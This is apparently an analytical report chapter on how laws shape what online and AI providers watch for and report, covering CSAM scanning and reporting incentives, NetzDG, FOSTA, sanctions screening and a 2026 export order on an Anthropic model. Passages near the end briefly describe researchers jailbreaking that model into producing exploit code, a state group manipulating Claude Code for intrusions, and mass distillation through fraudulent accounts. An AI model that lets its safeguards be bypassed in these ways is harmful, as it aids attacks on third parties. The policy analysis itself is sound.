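In Europe the law changed what companies were allowed to look for, while the American duty to report stayed the same. The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. It did not cover webmail or messaging apps, which had to follow only the general data protection rules, until a new definition of "electronic communications service" extended it to them on 21 December 2020. The directive has no exception for companies that search messages for child abuse, so their voluntary scanning lost its legal basis. Legislators had failed to agree on a temporary exception in time.

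NCMEC (2022) found that the reports it received about the EU fell by 46% in the first three weeks after that date, 51% in the first six and 58% in the first eighteen. In 2021 NCMEC made 555,831 reports available to EU countries, down 47% from 1,046,350 the year before, while its worldwide total rose by 35%. The EU's share of all reports dropped from 4.8% to 1.9%.

NCMEC warned that other factors can affect such figures, but the legal change is the most likely cause because the fall was fast and the figures rose everywhere else. Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft, Roblox and Yubo publicly promised to keep scanning despite the uncertainty, but Facebook, the largest reporter, stopped scanning private messages in the EU. Much of the fall may therefore reflect how Facebook's lawyers interpreted the new rules.

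The EU restored the permission in July 2021 with Regulation 2021/1232, a temporary exception that it later extended to 3 April 2026. The European Commission proposed extending it for two more years, but Parliament rejected this by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, and the exception expired. NCMEC announced in *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* that platforms could no longer voluntarily detect CSAM in the EU, and cited the earlier 58% fall. Germany's federal police office, the BKA, predicted a "drastic decline" in tips.

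That decline did not happen, at least in Germany in the first two months. In *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, an article for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Meister (2026) reported that the BKA, Germany's federal police office, had so far found no concrete link between the lapse and the number of reports. Monthly figures had dropped slightly, but they often fluctuate more than that. The German Bundestag's *Schriftliche Fragen* (2026), a collection of the government's written answers to members of parliament, gives a total of 91,242 reports from NCMEC for January to May 2026, or about 600 a day. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728, or about 560 a day, according to the interior ministry, the BKA and the national commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025).

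The outcome seems to have differed because the companies responded differently. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap all announced in 2026 that they would continue scanning. Meister explains that they now relied on other grounds, such as the Digital Services Act or their own terms of service, and concludes that the EU never needed a special law to permit scanning. The German figures support a narrower conclusion, because they cover only two months of the lapse and depend on four large companies accepting a legal risk that Facebook had refused to take in 2020. Smaller companies may have stopped scanning without changing the total much.

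The lapse ended on 31 July 2026, according to *EU Failure to Protect Children Online* (2026) by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet. The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that member states had finished adopting a new exception on 23 July. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* reports that Parliament had added the exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages.

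The new text should also produce some of the evidence missing elsewhere. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) says that providers who use the exception should publish how much data they process, how many cases they find and how often their tools are wrong. Providers should count abuse images separately from attempts to solicit children. The first reports are due within six months, and later ones every January. Unlike NCMEC's figures, which cover only what companies passed on, these will describe the searching itself. The new figures will probably not include conversations with chatbots, because the regulation covers messages between people.

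### Copyright, hate speech and terrorist content

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, shields hosts from copyright liability if they remove material when notified of infringement, but expressly does not require them to monitor uploads. YouTube nevertheless built the largest monitoring system of its kind, Content ID, which it launched in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for a billion dollars. Rights holders supply copies of their works, software compares every upload with them, and the owner of a matching work can block the video or take its advertising revenue.

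YouTube's first copyright transparency report counted more than 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021, about 99% of all copyright claims on the site. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the Content ID claims but won about 60% of those disputes. The law had named the harm nine years before Content ID existed, so naming it was not enough to bring about such a system. The threat of damages helped, as did the chance for rights holders and YouTube to earn money from infringing videos. Most hosts had no such chance. In interviews for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield found that many online services still handled a modest number of complaints by hand, while only some of the largest had adopted filters.

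From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts, such as incitement to hatred, within 24 hours of a complaint. They also had to publish figures on complaints twice a year, and they faced fines of up to €50 million. For the first half of 2018, Twitter reported about 265,000 complaints, YouTube about 215,000 and Facebook 1,704. Facebook's count was so low because users struggled to find its NetzDG form and because it handled most complaints under its own rules, outside the official count. In 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for incomplete reporting.

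Researchers have therefore looked for effects in what users wrote and did. Andres and Slivko compared the tweets of right-wing users in Germany with those of similar users in Austria, which had no such law at the time, and found that hateful language declined modestly in Germany. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz found that attacks on refugees fell more in German towns where the far right had more followers on Facebook. Both studies suggest that the law reduced hate, but they can't separate the effect of platforms detecting more of it from the effect of users being more careful because they knew the rules had changed.

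Germany amended NetzDG to make platforms send certain criminal posts, including threats, to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) from February 2022. The change could have provided a direct test of a reporting mandate, but Google and Meta challenged it in court. In March 2022, a court in Cologne ruled that EU law prevented Germany from imposing the duty on companies based in another member state, and the mandate never operated at full scale.

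With terrorist content, most of the detection came before the law. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes in December 2016, modelled on the one for child abuse images. By November 2017, Facebook said that of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material it removed, it found 99% before any user flagged it. The EU's regulation on terrorist content, which requires removal within an hour of an official order, did not apply until June 2022. The European Commission knew of at least 349 such orders by the end of 2023, while Facebook alone was removing millions of pieces of terrorist content every quarter.

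The law may still have mattered. European governments had pressed the companies on terrorism since 2015 and had threatened to legislate if the companies did too little, so the companies may have built their tools partly to avoid a stricter law. Comparing the months before and after June 2022 would miss that effect.

### When companies close a service instead

A law can also lead a company to stop offering the service where the harm occurs. The US law FOSTA, signed in April 2018, removed part of the immunity that websites have for what their users post. It made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, and exposed sites to lawsuits if they knowingly assisted sex trafficking. It did not require anyone to monitor or report.

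Craigslist, the classified advertising site, closed its personal ads within days of the Senate's vote, saying it could not risk its other services. Monitoring the ads would have been expensive, and anything moderators found could have been used as evidence that the company knew. Reddit banned several forums related to sex work around the same time.

In 2021, the US Government Accountability Office reported that the market for online sex advertising had split among many sites, several hosted abroad, and that the police found it harder to gather tips and evidence. Prosecutors had used FOSTA's new criminal offence only once. FOSTA was not the only cause of the split, because the FBI had seized Backpage, the leading site for such advertisements, under older laws a few days before the president signed the bill. A company that closes a section has nothing left there to detect or report, so a fall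 in its figures may mean only that the harm has moved.

AI companies can make the same choice. Families had sued Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over the deaths of teenagers. In November 2025, the company ended open-ended conversations for users under 18.

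## Why do required reports often say so little?

The US statute lets providers decide almost everything a report contains and penalises only the failure to file. None of the roughly 1.1 million reports that Amazon filed in 2025 about its AI training data gave the police a suspect, victim or location, and in April 2026 Amazon disclosed that 99.6% of them were false alarms. Other companies' reports have the same two faults to a lesser degree. Some describe nothing illegal, and others describe a real crime but leave out what the police need to pursue it.

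### When a needless report is cheaper than silence

Suppose a provider finds an image that may or may not be CSAM. Let p be the probability that it is, F the fine for failing to report it, and q the chance that the authorities would discover the failure and punish it. Silence then costs the provider p × q × F on average. Filing costs c, which is mostly staff time. If nobody penalises needless reports, a provider that simply minimises its costs will file whenever

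p × q × F > c, which is the same as p > c ÷ (q × F).

The maximum fine for a smaller provider's first failure to report is $600,000. If we assume, for illustration, a 1-in-1,000 chance of punishment and a filing cost of $6, the expected fine for not reporting an illegal image is $600. The provider then saves money by reporting any image with more than a 1% chance (6 ÷ 600) of being illegal, so it reports an image even when it is 98% sure that the image is legal. Under the $150,000 maximum that applied before 2024, the threshold would have been 4%. Automation can matter even more than the fine. If software files the report for 6 cents, the threshold drops to 1 in 10,000, and the provider has no reason to have a person look at the image first, because even a $1 check costs far more than the report it might prevent.

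This is defensive reporting. A company files doubtful reports because the law punishes a missing report but not a needless one. Charging the company d for each needless report would raise the average cost of filing to c + (1 − p) × d. If d were $600, the threshold in the example would rise from 1% to about 50%.

The same incentive leads providers to file reports with little detail. The fine depends on whether a provider files a report, not on what the report contains, so each added detail takes more work without reducing the risk of a fine.

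The model probably overstates the role of fines in the CSAM system. The statute punishes only a knowing and willful failure to report, so a provider that honestly doubted an image is unlikely to be fined. Companies do blame the law, however. *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026) reports that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, told a New Mexico court in March 2026 that federal law was the reason for the company's over-reporting. State officials had described many of Meta's tips as "trash". Sinha was defending Meta, so the law was a convenient explanation.

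### Banks that cry wolf

American banks have worked under a similar incentive since 1996. They must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect money laundering, and regulators fine them for failing to file but not for filing needlessly. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models the consequences. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction. Monitoring gives it a high or low signal of laundering, which is correct with probability δ, and the bank then decides whether to file. The government sees whether the bank filed but not the signal, and decides how hard to investigate. If it later prosecutes laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

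If the fine is very low, the bank does not monitor. In a middle range, it monitors and reports only the high signals, so the government knows where to look. Above that range, the bank finds it cheaper to report the low signals too, by the same threshold rule as in the example above. Because it then reports everything, the government catches no more launderers than if the bank had not monitored. Society is worse off than with no fines, because it has paid for the monitoring and the paperwork.

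Sometimes there is no middle range. If α is the share of transactions that are laundering, m the cost of monitoring and c the cost of filing, a suitable fine exists only when

m ≤ c × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) ÷ (1 − δ).

Suppose 1% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. If monitoring costs more than about eight times as much as filing a report, any fine large enough to make the bank monitor will also make it report everything. Takáts therefore recommends lower fines and a fee that banks would pay for each report. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole.

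The American figures up to 2004 fit the model. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, imposed $0.1 million in fines in 2002 and $35 million in 2004. Banks' filings grew steeply, while prosecutions for money laundering declined after peaking in 1999. But prosecutors' priorities may have changed after the attacks of September 2001, so the decline is weak evidence that the extra reports did harm.

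Evidence from Italy suggests that official pressure can also produce useful reports. *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) compared banks' reports before and after official inspections, using data on what investigators did with them. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, including more that were useful to investigators. Inspections may improve reports even if fines dilute them, because inspectors can examine how a bank detects and judges suspicious activity, while a fine for a missed report punishes only the failure to file.

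US banks and other financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). Investigators use them, and the IRS found such reports on the main subject in nearly 80% of its criminal investigations in fiscal 2025. But only 11.7% of its investigations began with a filing of any kind from a financial institution, which suggests that the reports are more useful for looking up people already under investigation than for starting new cases. FinCEN has not released all the data that people outside the government would need to work out how many reports go unused, as the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains. In October 2025 FinCEN issued guidance meant to move banks' effort away from low-value reports.

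### Amazon's million reports

Amazon uses hash matching to check public web data before training a model on it. It reports the matches through a separate account, Amazon AI Services, which filed 30,759 reports in 2024 and 1,098,047 in 2025.

Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports contained "very little to almost no information" about where the files came from or whether they were still online (reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, 2026). Amazon replied that the data came from third parties and that it did not have the details an actionable report would need. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had told NCMEC this when it set up the account in 2024. It kept that account separate so that these reports "would not dilute the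 efficacy" of its others, which was an attempt to contain a version of the problem Takáts describes.

NCMEC did not know that most of the matches were wrong. It learned only in January 2026 that Amazon had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold" for its scans, which counted even loose resemblances as matches. In April, Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that its staff had finally reviewed the files and found that only 4,376 were CSAM. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports, about 5% of everything the CyberTipline received in 2025.

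A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning training data. Amazon scanned billions of files, so it lost almost nothing by discarding a million innocent ones. Even if "billions" means only two billion, the software wrongly flagged at most about one file in 1,800. But real CSAM made up only about two files in a million, so false alarms outnumbered it by 250 to 1.

The mistake was to use the same threshold for reporting. Because filing was automated and false reports carried no penalty, Amazon had little reason to pay for human checks, as the model predicts. Fear of a fine may have played only a small part, since Amazon said its motive was not to miss anything, and no law required it to scan the data. Its claim that it lacked useful details was only partly right. After Grassley's inquiry began, Amazon found web addresses for some of the confirmed files and gave them to NCMEC, which can ask the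 sites hosting the files to remove them.

### One checkbox for everything

Amazon had ticked the "Generative AI" box on these reports. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The headline said AI-generated images were "flooding the internet". A press release for a Senate bill on training data then cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. The newspaper corrected its story a day later to say that the total also included attempts to create such material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that the corrected description was still wrong for most of the reports. According to Amazon, none of its reports concerned an AI-generated image.

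The misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg's investigation six months later. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the reports behind the headline involved no AI-generated CSAM. She blamed Amazon for flooding NCMEC with useless reports, but held NCMEC responsible for the form. NCMEC's technical documentation defined a ticked box to mean that a file was believed to be AI-generated, but NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies also ticked it for other things, such as known CSAM images in training data and typed requests for CSAM. Pfefferkorn asked for separate options, arguing that Congress could not make sound policy based on a mistaken figure. She also questioned why NCMEC had not found out what was happening when Amazon's reports jumped from 84 a day to more than 2,000.

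NCMEC answered that it was in the early stages of a several-year rebuild of its reporting system, partly so that reports could include more detail. It said companies choose almost everything that goes into a report, so even a perfect form would be only as useful as what they entered. Amazon, for example, had not included the file or even its hash.

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* now breaks down the 2025 total. All the figures are minimums except Amazon's, which is rounded.

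| AI-linked reports to NCMEC in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies said they had found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, no text prompt included | 145,000 |
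| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but too little information to know how | 133,000 |

Only about 7,000 reports clearly concern people who had made or possessed AI-generated CSAM. The breakdown also seems inconsistent with NCMEC's statement to Bloomberg that companies other than Amazon had made just "a handful" of reports about training data.

Although the checkbox led people to overestimate how many reports concerned AI-generated images, companies failed to mark most of the files that were AI-generated. By the end of 2025 they had marked just over 11,000 images and videos, while NCMEC's staff had identified more than 158,000 since 2023. Amazon's reports presumably do not affect this comparison, because they contained no files. Some of the gap may be due to honest uncertainty, since a social network often cannot tell how a user's picture was made.

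### How many reports can the police use?

In 2024, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed police officers, platform staff and NCMEC employees for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. Police had more reports than they could investigate, but the deeper problem was deciding which to investigate first. Two reports might each describe someone who had uploaded a single image, and only an investigation would show that one of them was abusing a child. Platforms often left out useful details, partly because they had too few engineers working on reporting. Since then, Congress has given police more time to obtain the evidence and NCMEC has begun bundling duplicate reports of viral content, but many reports still lack basic details.

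In 2025, more than 10% of companies' reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence took place and refer the report to local police. Amazon's training-data reports account for around half of these. Of the companies that filed at least 100 reports, twelve failed to give adequate location details in more than half of theirs. Four of the twelve are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, xAI, Character.AI and Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software. None of Invoke's 2,838 reports contained a usable location, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

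Grassley published that figure in April 2026 as he opened an inquiry into eight companies that had together filed 81% of the 2025 reports. Grindr, a dating app, included some form of location in 35% of its reports in 2024 but only 4% in 2025. TikTok regularly reported material unrelated to child exploitation, including videos of adults and of clothed children, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper also reported that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports because they contained too little information to open an investigation. Meta (2026) told Grassley it was "disappointed" by NCMEC's account of its reporting.

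More than 80% of the Snapchat reports on which police gave feedback were not actionable, though officers may be more likely to comment on bad reports than on good ones. NCMEC's main complaint about Roblox, a gaming platform, was that it reported too little. Roblox filed far fewer reports than the public did about groups that coerce children on its platform into harming themselves, although providers had been required to report enticement since 2024.

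The annual total doesn't show these differences. At least 1.09 million of the 2025 reports did not represent a real child, but End OSEAC Coalition's *STOP CSAM Letter*, which urges Congress to change the reporting rules, cites the total of more than 21 million and says each report "represents a real child".

### Would better forms solve the problem?

One remedy is to make the form more precise and require basic facts in every report. Companies' improvements in 2026 support this, because they show that much of the missing information was available all along. At first, more than 90% of xAI's 135,000 reports from 2025 were unusable because they contained so little about the user. After NCMEC met xAI's staff and then complained to X Corp., xAI refiled all its past reports with fuller details, including locations. In the first months of 2026, NCMEC saw significant improvements from xAI, Grindr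 and Amazon AI Services.

By August all eight companies had made changes, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. Amazon's staff now check matches from the public web before the company reports them, and its reports include the file and its web address. xAI added users' names and email addresses and the prompts behind generated images. Grindr had refiled about 7,000 reports with location details and promised to refile some 54,000 more. The number of reports did not necessarily fall as they became more detailed. When xAI replied to Grassley, it had already filed more than 127,000 reports in 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025, according to the committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*.

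These changes came about because a senator had published each company's failings, so a bad report could now damage a company's reputation. In the model, that risk works like a charge on needless reports. The changes did not come from a new law or a new form, and the existing fines stayed the same. The pressure may fade, however, and the inquiry did not cover Invoke AI or Character.AI. The committee's summary gives no figure for how many of the 2026 reports police could use, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

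A minimum-content rule would apply to every provider and would not depend on a senator's interest. It would also discourage the most doubtful reports by making reports more expensive to file, much as Takáts's fee would. The rule suits services with user accounts, which usually hold the names and internet addresses that police need. It would be less useful for training data, where there is no user to identify and the best available lead may be a web address. More detail would not have fixed Amazon's false alarms either, because a million complete reports about innocent images would have given NCMEC even more to read.

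Banks have to monitor their customers, but providers search for CSAM voluntarily, so a provider that finds reporting too burdensome can avoid some of it by searching less. Amazon's scan, which no law required, kept 4,376 abuse files out of its training data and led NCMEC to the web addresses of some of them.

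## How do sanctions and export controls change whom providers watch?

A provider can lawfully search less for CSAM, but it cannot reduce its exposure to sanctions law by screening customers less, because civil liability for sanctions violations is strict. Sanctions screening checks who customers are, who owns them and where they are against lists of sanctioned people and places. A provider can finish this before a customer uses the service, whereas monitoring for CSAM or threats examines what users do, such as the files they upload or the messages they type.

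Of the laws covered so far, sanctions and export controls have the clearest effect on what providers look for. But they mostly lead providers to learn more about who their customers are, which is weak evidence of what those customers will do.

### What sanctions law requires of an AI service

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers US sanctions, which include a ban on dealing with listed people. *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet* (Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) explains that the ban extends to indirect dealings and to anyone located in a comprehensively sanctioned country such as Cuba, Iran or North Korea. The ban covers services as well as goods and money, and that includes chatbot subscriptions.

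An AI provider has to check its business customers' names against sanctions lists and also know something about their shareholders. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is off limits if listed persons together own half or more of it, even if the company itself is not listed. For example, a provider may not serve a firm if one listed person owns 30% of it and another owns 20%.

A company has 10 business days to send OFAC the required reports of frozen property and rejected transactions. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives the example of a listed person who applies for a bank account and sends an initial deposit. The bank must refuse to open the account but freeze the deposit. By the same logic, an AI company that discovered that a listed person had prepaid for access to its models could not simply refund the money.

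Talk alone does not trigger this duty. If a customer only asks whether they can send money to Iran, the bank has nothing to reject and files no report. Likewise, a provider does not have to report a user to OFAC just for asking a chatbot how to hide a shipment from sanctions inspectors. The mandate covers dealings with certain people, and most of what users write to a chatbot falls outside it.

Wilful violations are crimes, and Enzer and colleagues warn that a company which deliberately avoids screening could face prosecution for wilful blindness.

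### Microsoft's screening failures

OFAC's April 2023 settlement with Microsoft shows what the agency considers inadequate screening. Between 2012 and 2019, Microsoft companies supplied about $12.1 million of software and related services to customers who were on the sanctions lists, were owned by listed persons, or were in places such as Cuba, Iran and Crimea. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations, 1,252 of them under its Ukraine and Russia sanctions.

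Microsoft screened its customers, but it often sold through resellers and did not always learn who the final customer was. When it did have useful names, addresses and tax numbers, its system failed to combine them. The system also missed names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, and subsidiaries of companies on sanctions lists. In one instance, employees in Russia got around a refusal by using a false name for the customer.

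The maximum penalty was about $404.6 million, but Microsoft paid OFAC just under $3 million, or about $2,200 per violation. Because Microsoft had disclosed the violations itself and OFAC judged them not to be egregious, OFAC started its calculation from about half the value of the sales. It then halved that figure for Microsoft's cooperation and repairs to its screening system. A company can earn credit for disclosure only if it has found the violations, so it has a reason to search past sales as well as check new customers.

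The reseller problem also applies to AI. Many people use Claude or ChatGPT through another company's product, and the model's developer may know only that company.

### Country lists, ownership rules and identity checks

Sanctions law permits dealings with anyone it does not prohibit. OpenAI instead lists the countries and territories it supports and warns that use from anywhere else can lead to suspension, according to the Substack writer Okhodjaev. The list leaves out Russia and Belarus. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in 2025 that ChatGPT is also unavailable in China. The United States has no comprehensive embargo on any of these three countries, so a country list can exclude far more people than sanctions law does.

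A company's published list of supported countries reveals little about how strictly the company enforces it. In mid-2024, OpenAI changed its monitoring and began to act more firmly against traffic from unsupported places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Okhodjaev points out that OpenAI had not removed these countries from its list, because they had never been on it.

Anthropic's own restrictions now cover ownership as well as location. According to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies in unsupported regions had been using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, so it now excludes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore were being used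 to get around controls.

Anthropic's rule resembles OFAC's 50 Percent Rule but is based on where a company's owners have their headquarters, not on whether they are on a sanctions list. It covers many more companies because most Chinese companies are not on a sanctions list. Anthropic justified the change by arguing that Chinese law can compel companies to share data with intelligence services, and that such companies could use Claude to improve competing models. Companies already had a method for enforcing this kind of rule because of sanctions law, although that law did not require Anthropic's rule.

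Each of the usual checks establishes a different fact about a customer, and each has a known weakness.

| Check | What it can establish | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Where a connection appears to come from | A virtual private network (VPN) shows another country; travellers look like residents |
| Payment details | Where a card was issued or a bill is sent | Someone else pays, or a reseller does |
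| Name screening | Whether a name resembles one on a list | Aliases, other alphabets, innocent people with the same name |
| Ownership records | Who controls a company | Layers of subsidiaries; incomplete registers |
| Identity document | Whose document the user has shown | Stolen or borrowed identities; some documents do not show nationality |

Providers have begun to use the last of these for their more powerful models. From April 2025, OpenAI required developers to verify their organisation with a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through its programming interface (API). The document had to come from a supported country, and one person's document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. That limit makes it harder to open many accounts, even for someone with a genuine passport.

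### The order that barred foreign nationals

Export controls restrict what may leave a country and who abroad may have it. They can also apply inside the country, because US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export". Until 2026, the US government applied them to AI mainly by restricting chips and other hardware.

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. At 5:21 pm that Friday, it received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according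 to the law firm HSF Kramer, and disabled both models for everyone.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the government's order to Anthropic the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Egan's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government had still not published the order three days later.

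Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its existing checks were not designed to do so. A French engineer living in Chicago has an American internet address, phone number and bank card, while an American student in Paris may have French ones. Sorting users by location would have let in the engineer, whom the order barred, and shut out the student, whom it did not bar.

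Business customers made this even harder. Greenberg Traurig notes that the restriction could cover API calls, internal company tools and autonomous agents, as well as people who log in to Claude. If a bank's software sends requests to Fable 5, Anthropic sees the bank's account but may not know which employee asked the question. To comply selectively, Anthropic would have needed every such customer to sort its staff by nationality, also within 90 minutes.

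Michael Volkov, a former federal prosecutor quoted by the investor news site Oninvest, blamed the global shutdown on Anthropic's failure to build a system for identifying foreign nationals. The criticism is partly fair, since deemed exports were an old concept and Anthropic had advance warning that its models worried the government. But such a system would have meant collecting citizenship data from a very large number of people before any rule required it. Even with that data, a company would still have had to account for foreign nationals among its customers' employees.

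Nationality was a poor measure of the danger. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An American hacker could have used the same method, and would have kept access if Anthropic had been able to apply the order selectively. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Officials felt they had proof of a national security risk and described export controls as a last resort after hours of talks, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, citing Politico.

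The dispute ended with closer monitoring of conduct. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more innocent coding requests. It also promised to notify the government of significant patterns of misuse and significant jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Access began to return the next day. The order thus led to a new flow of reports to the government that no reporting mandate required.

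Anthropic also updated its privacy policy while the restrictions were in force to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that it did so to comply with the order. The policy does not show how much of this data Anthropic collects. Still, the change is unusually direct evidence that law shapes what providers look for, because it came so soon after a legal order about the same subject.

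The law is unsettled on whether export controls can cover live use of a model over the internet. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, has sued the government over the order.

### Watching for companies that copy the model

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, has given providers a commercial reason to identify their customers. Developers commonly distil their own models, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. A rival that breaks these terms can reproduce some of a model's abilities without paying for the research, and may leave out the original model's safeguards.

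In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary programmer could easily reach, so looking at one account at a time would have revealed little. A provider has to find signs that many accounts belong together, such as shared payment details or similar prompts arriving at the same time.

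This work combines the two objects of monitoring. Shared payment details or a proxy network may connect the accounts, while their prompts show what the operator wants from the model. It also weakens the case that laws determine what providers watch for, because Anthropic searched for these accounts to protect its own product. That motive is now hard to separate from national security. Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule cited both national security and distillation, and its stock-market filing of October 2026 linked distillation to geopolitical tension, according to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

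### Lawful users shut out

Sanctions law allows some services to people in embargoed countries. In September 2022, during mass protests in Iran, the Treasury issued General License D-2, which authorised American companies to provide Iranians with many tools for communicating over the internet. It listed social media, video calls, online learning, automated translation and cloud services that support such tools as examples. The licence came out two months before ChatGPT and does not name chatbots. A chatbot that translates and teaches resembles several of the listed services, but whether it counts as a tool for exchanging communications is debatable.

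The provider has little to gain from settling that argument. Suppose a violation costs $2,200, the average in Microsoft's case, and OFAC learns of one in ten. Serving a prohibited customer then costs $220 on average. If a subscriber brings in $22 of profit a year, the provider should refuse anyone with more than a 10% chance of being prohibited (22 ÷ 220). A free user brings in no direct profit, so any risk is enough reason to refuse. Real companies also care about reputation and growth, but sanctions law doesn't penalize them for turning away a lawful user. The same imbalance that leads to defensive reporting leads here to refusals.

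Older technology companies have made such mistakes. In December 2018, the workplace messaging service Slack closed the accounts of people who had connected from embargoed countries, including some who lived elsewhere and had only visited Iran. It apologised and restored accounts. GitHub, which hosts software projects, restricted developers in Iran in 2019 and restored full service there in January 2021, after obtaining a specific licence from OFAC. GitHub's case shows a company can serve such users if it is willing to spend the time and legal fees.

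No comparable public figure exists for AI. Providers must report rejected transactions to OFAC, but a person in Tehran who finds a chatbot's website blocked has probably not attempted a transaction, so even OFAC may never learn how many people these blocks exclude.

### Harmful users who pass

Some sanctioned users pass the checks by pretending to be someone else. *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (Shaheen, Connor and colleagues, 2026) describes how North Korean workers have obtained remote technology jobs at American companies with stolen identities, AI-generated documents and computers that made them appear to be in the United States. In April 2026, courts sentenced two Americans for assisting one such scheme, which had earned North Korea more than $5 million. Employers interviewed these workers and paid them every month without realising who they were,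 and an AI provider usually knows much less about a subscriber. Shaheen and colleagues recommend watching for signs of concealment, such as suspicious VPN use, inconsistent personal details and requests to pay third parties. Even sanctions screening therefore depends partly on how customers behave.

Anthropic's stock-market filing describes another group that gained access. In September 2025, the month it tightened its ownership rule, the company concluded that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. A few attempts succeeded. The group had been able to use Claude Code whatever names and locations its accounts had given.

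Many dangerous users have no need to hide their identity or location. The Tumbler Ridge killer, who lived in Canada, and the woman who threatened the Florida sheriff's office would both have passed a perfect identity check.

### How much effort goes into screening?

The best public evidence is an undated job advertisement in which Anthropic describes a dedicated sanctions and regulatory team that also handles export controls and AI safety regulation. The person hired would set thresholds for screening customers against lists, review difficult cases, assess resellers and help decide when to disclose a violation. The advertisement shows that someone is responsible for this work, but it does not give the team's size or budget.

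According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic also admits in the October filing that its trade-control measures have not always been effective, that third parties have circumvented them, and that it has voluntarily disclosed noncompliance. They don't give the number of violations or customers. Microsoft's settlement illustrates the incentive to make such disclosures, since a company that reports its violations early can expect a much smaller penalty.

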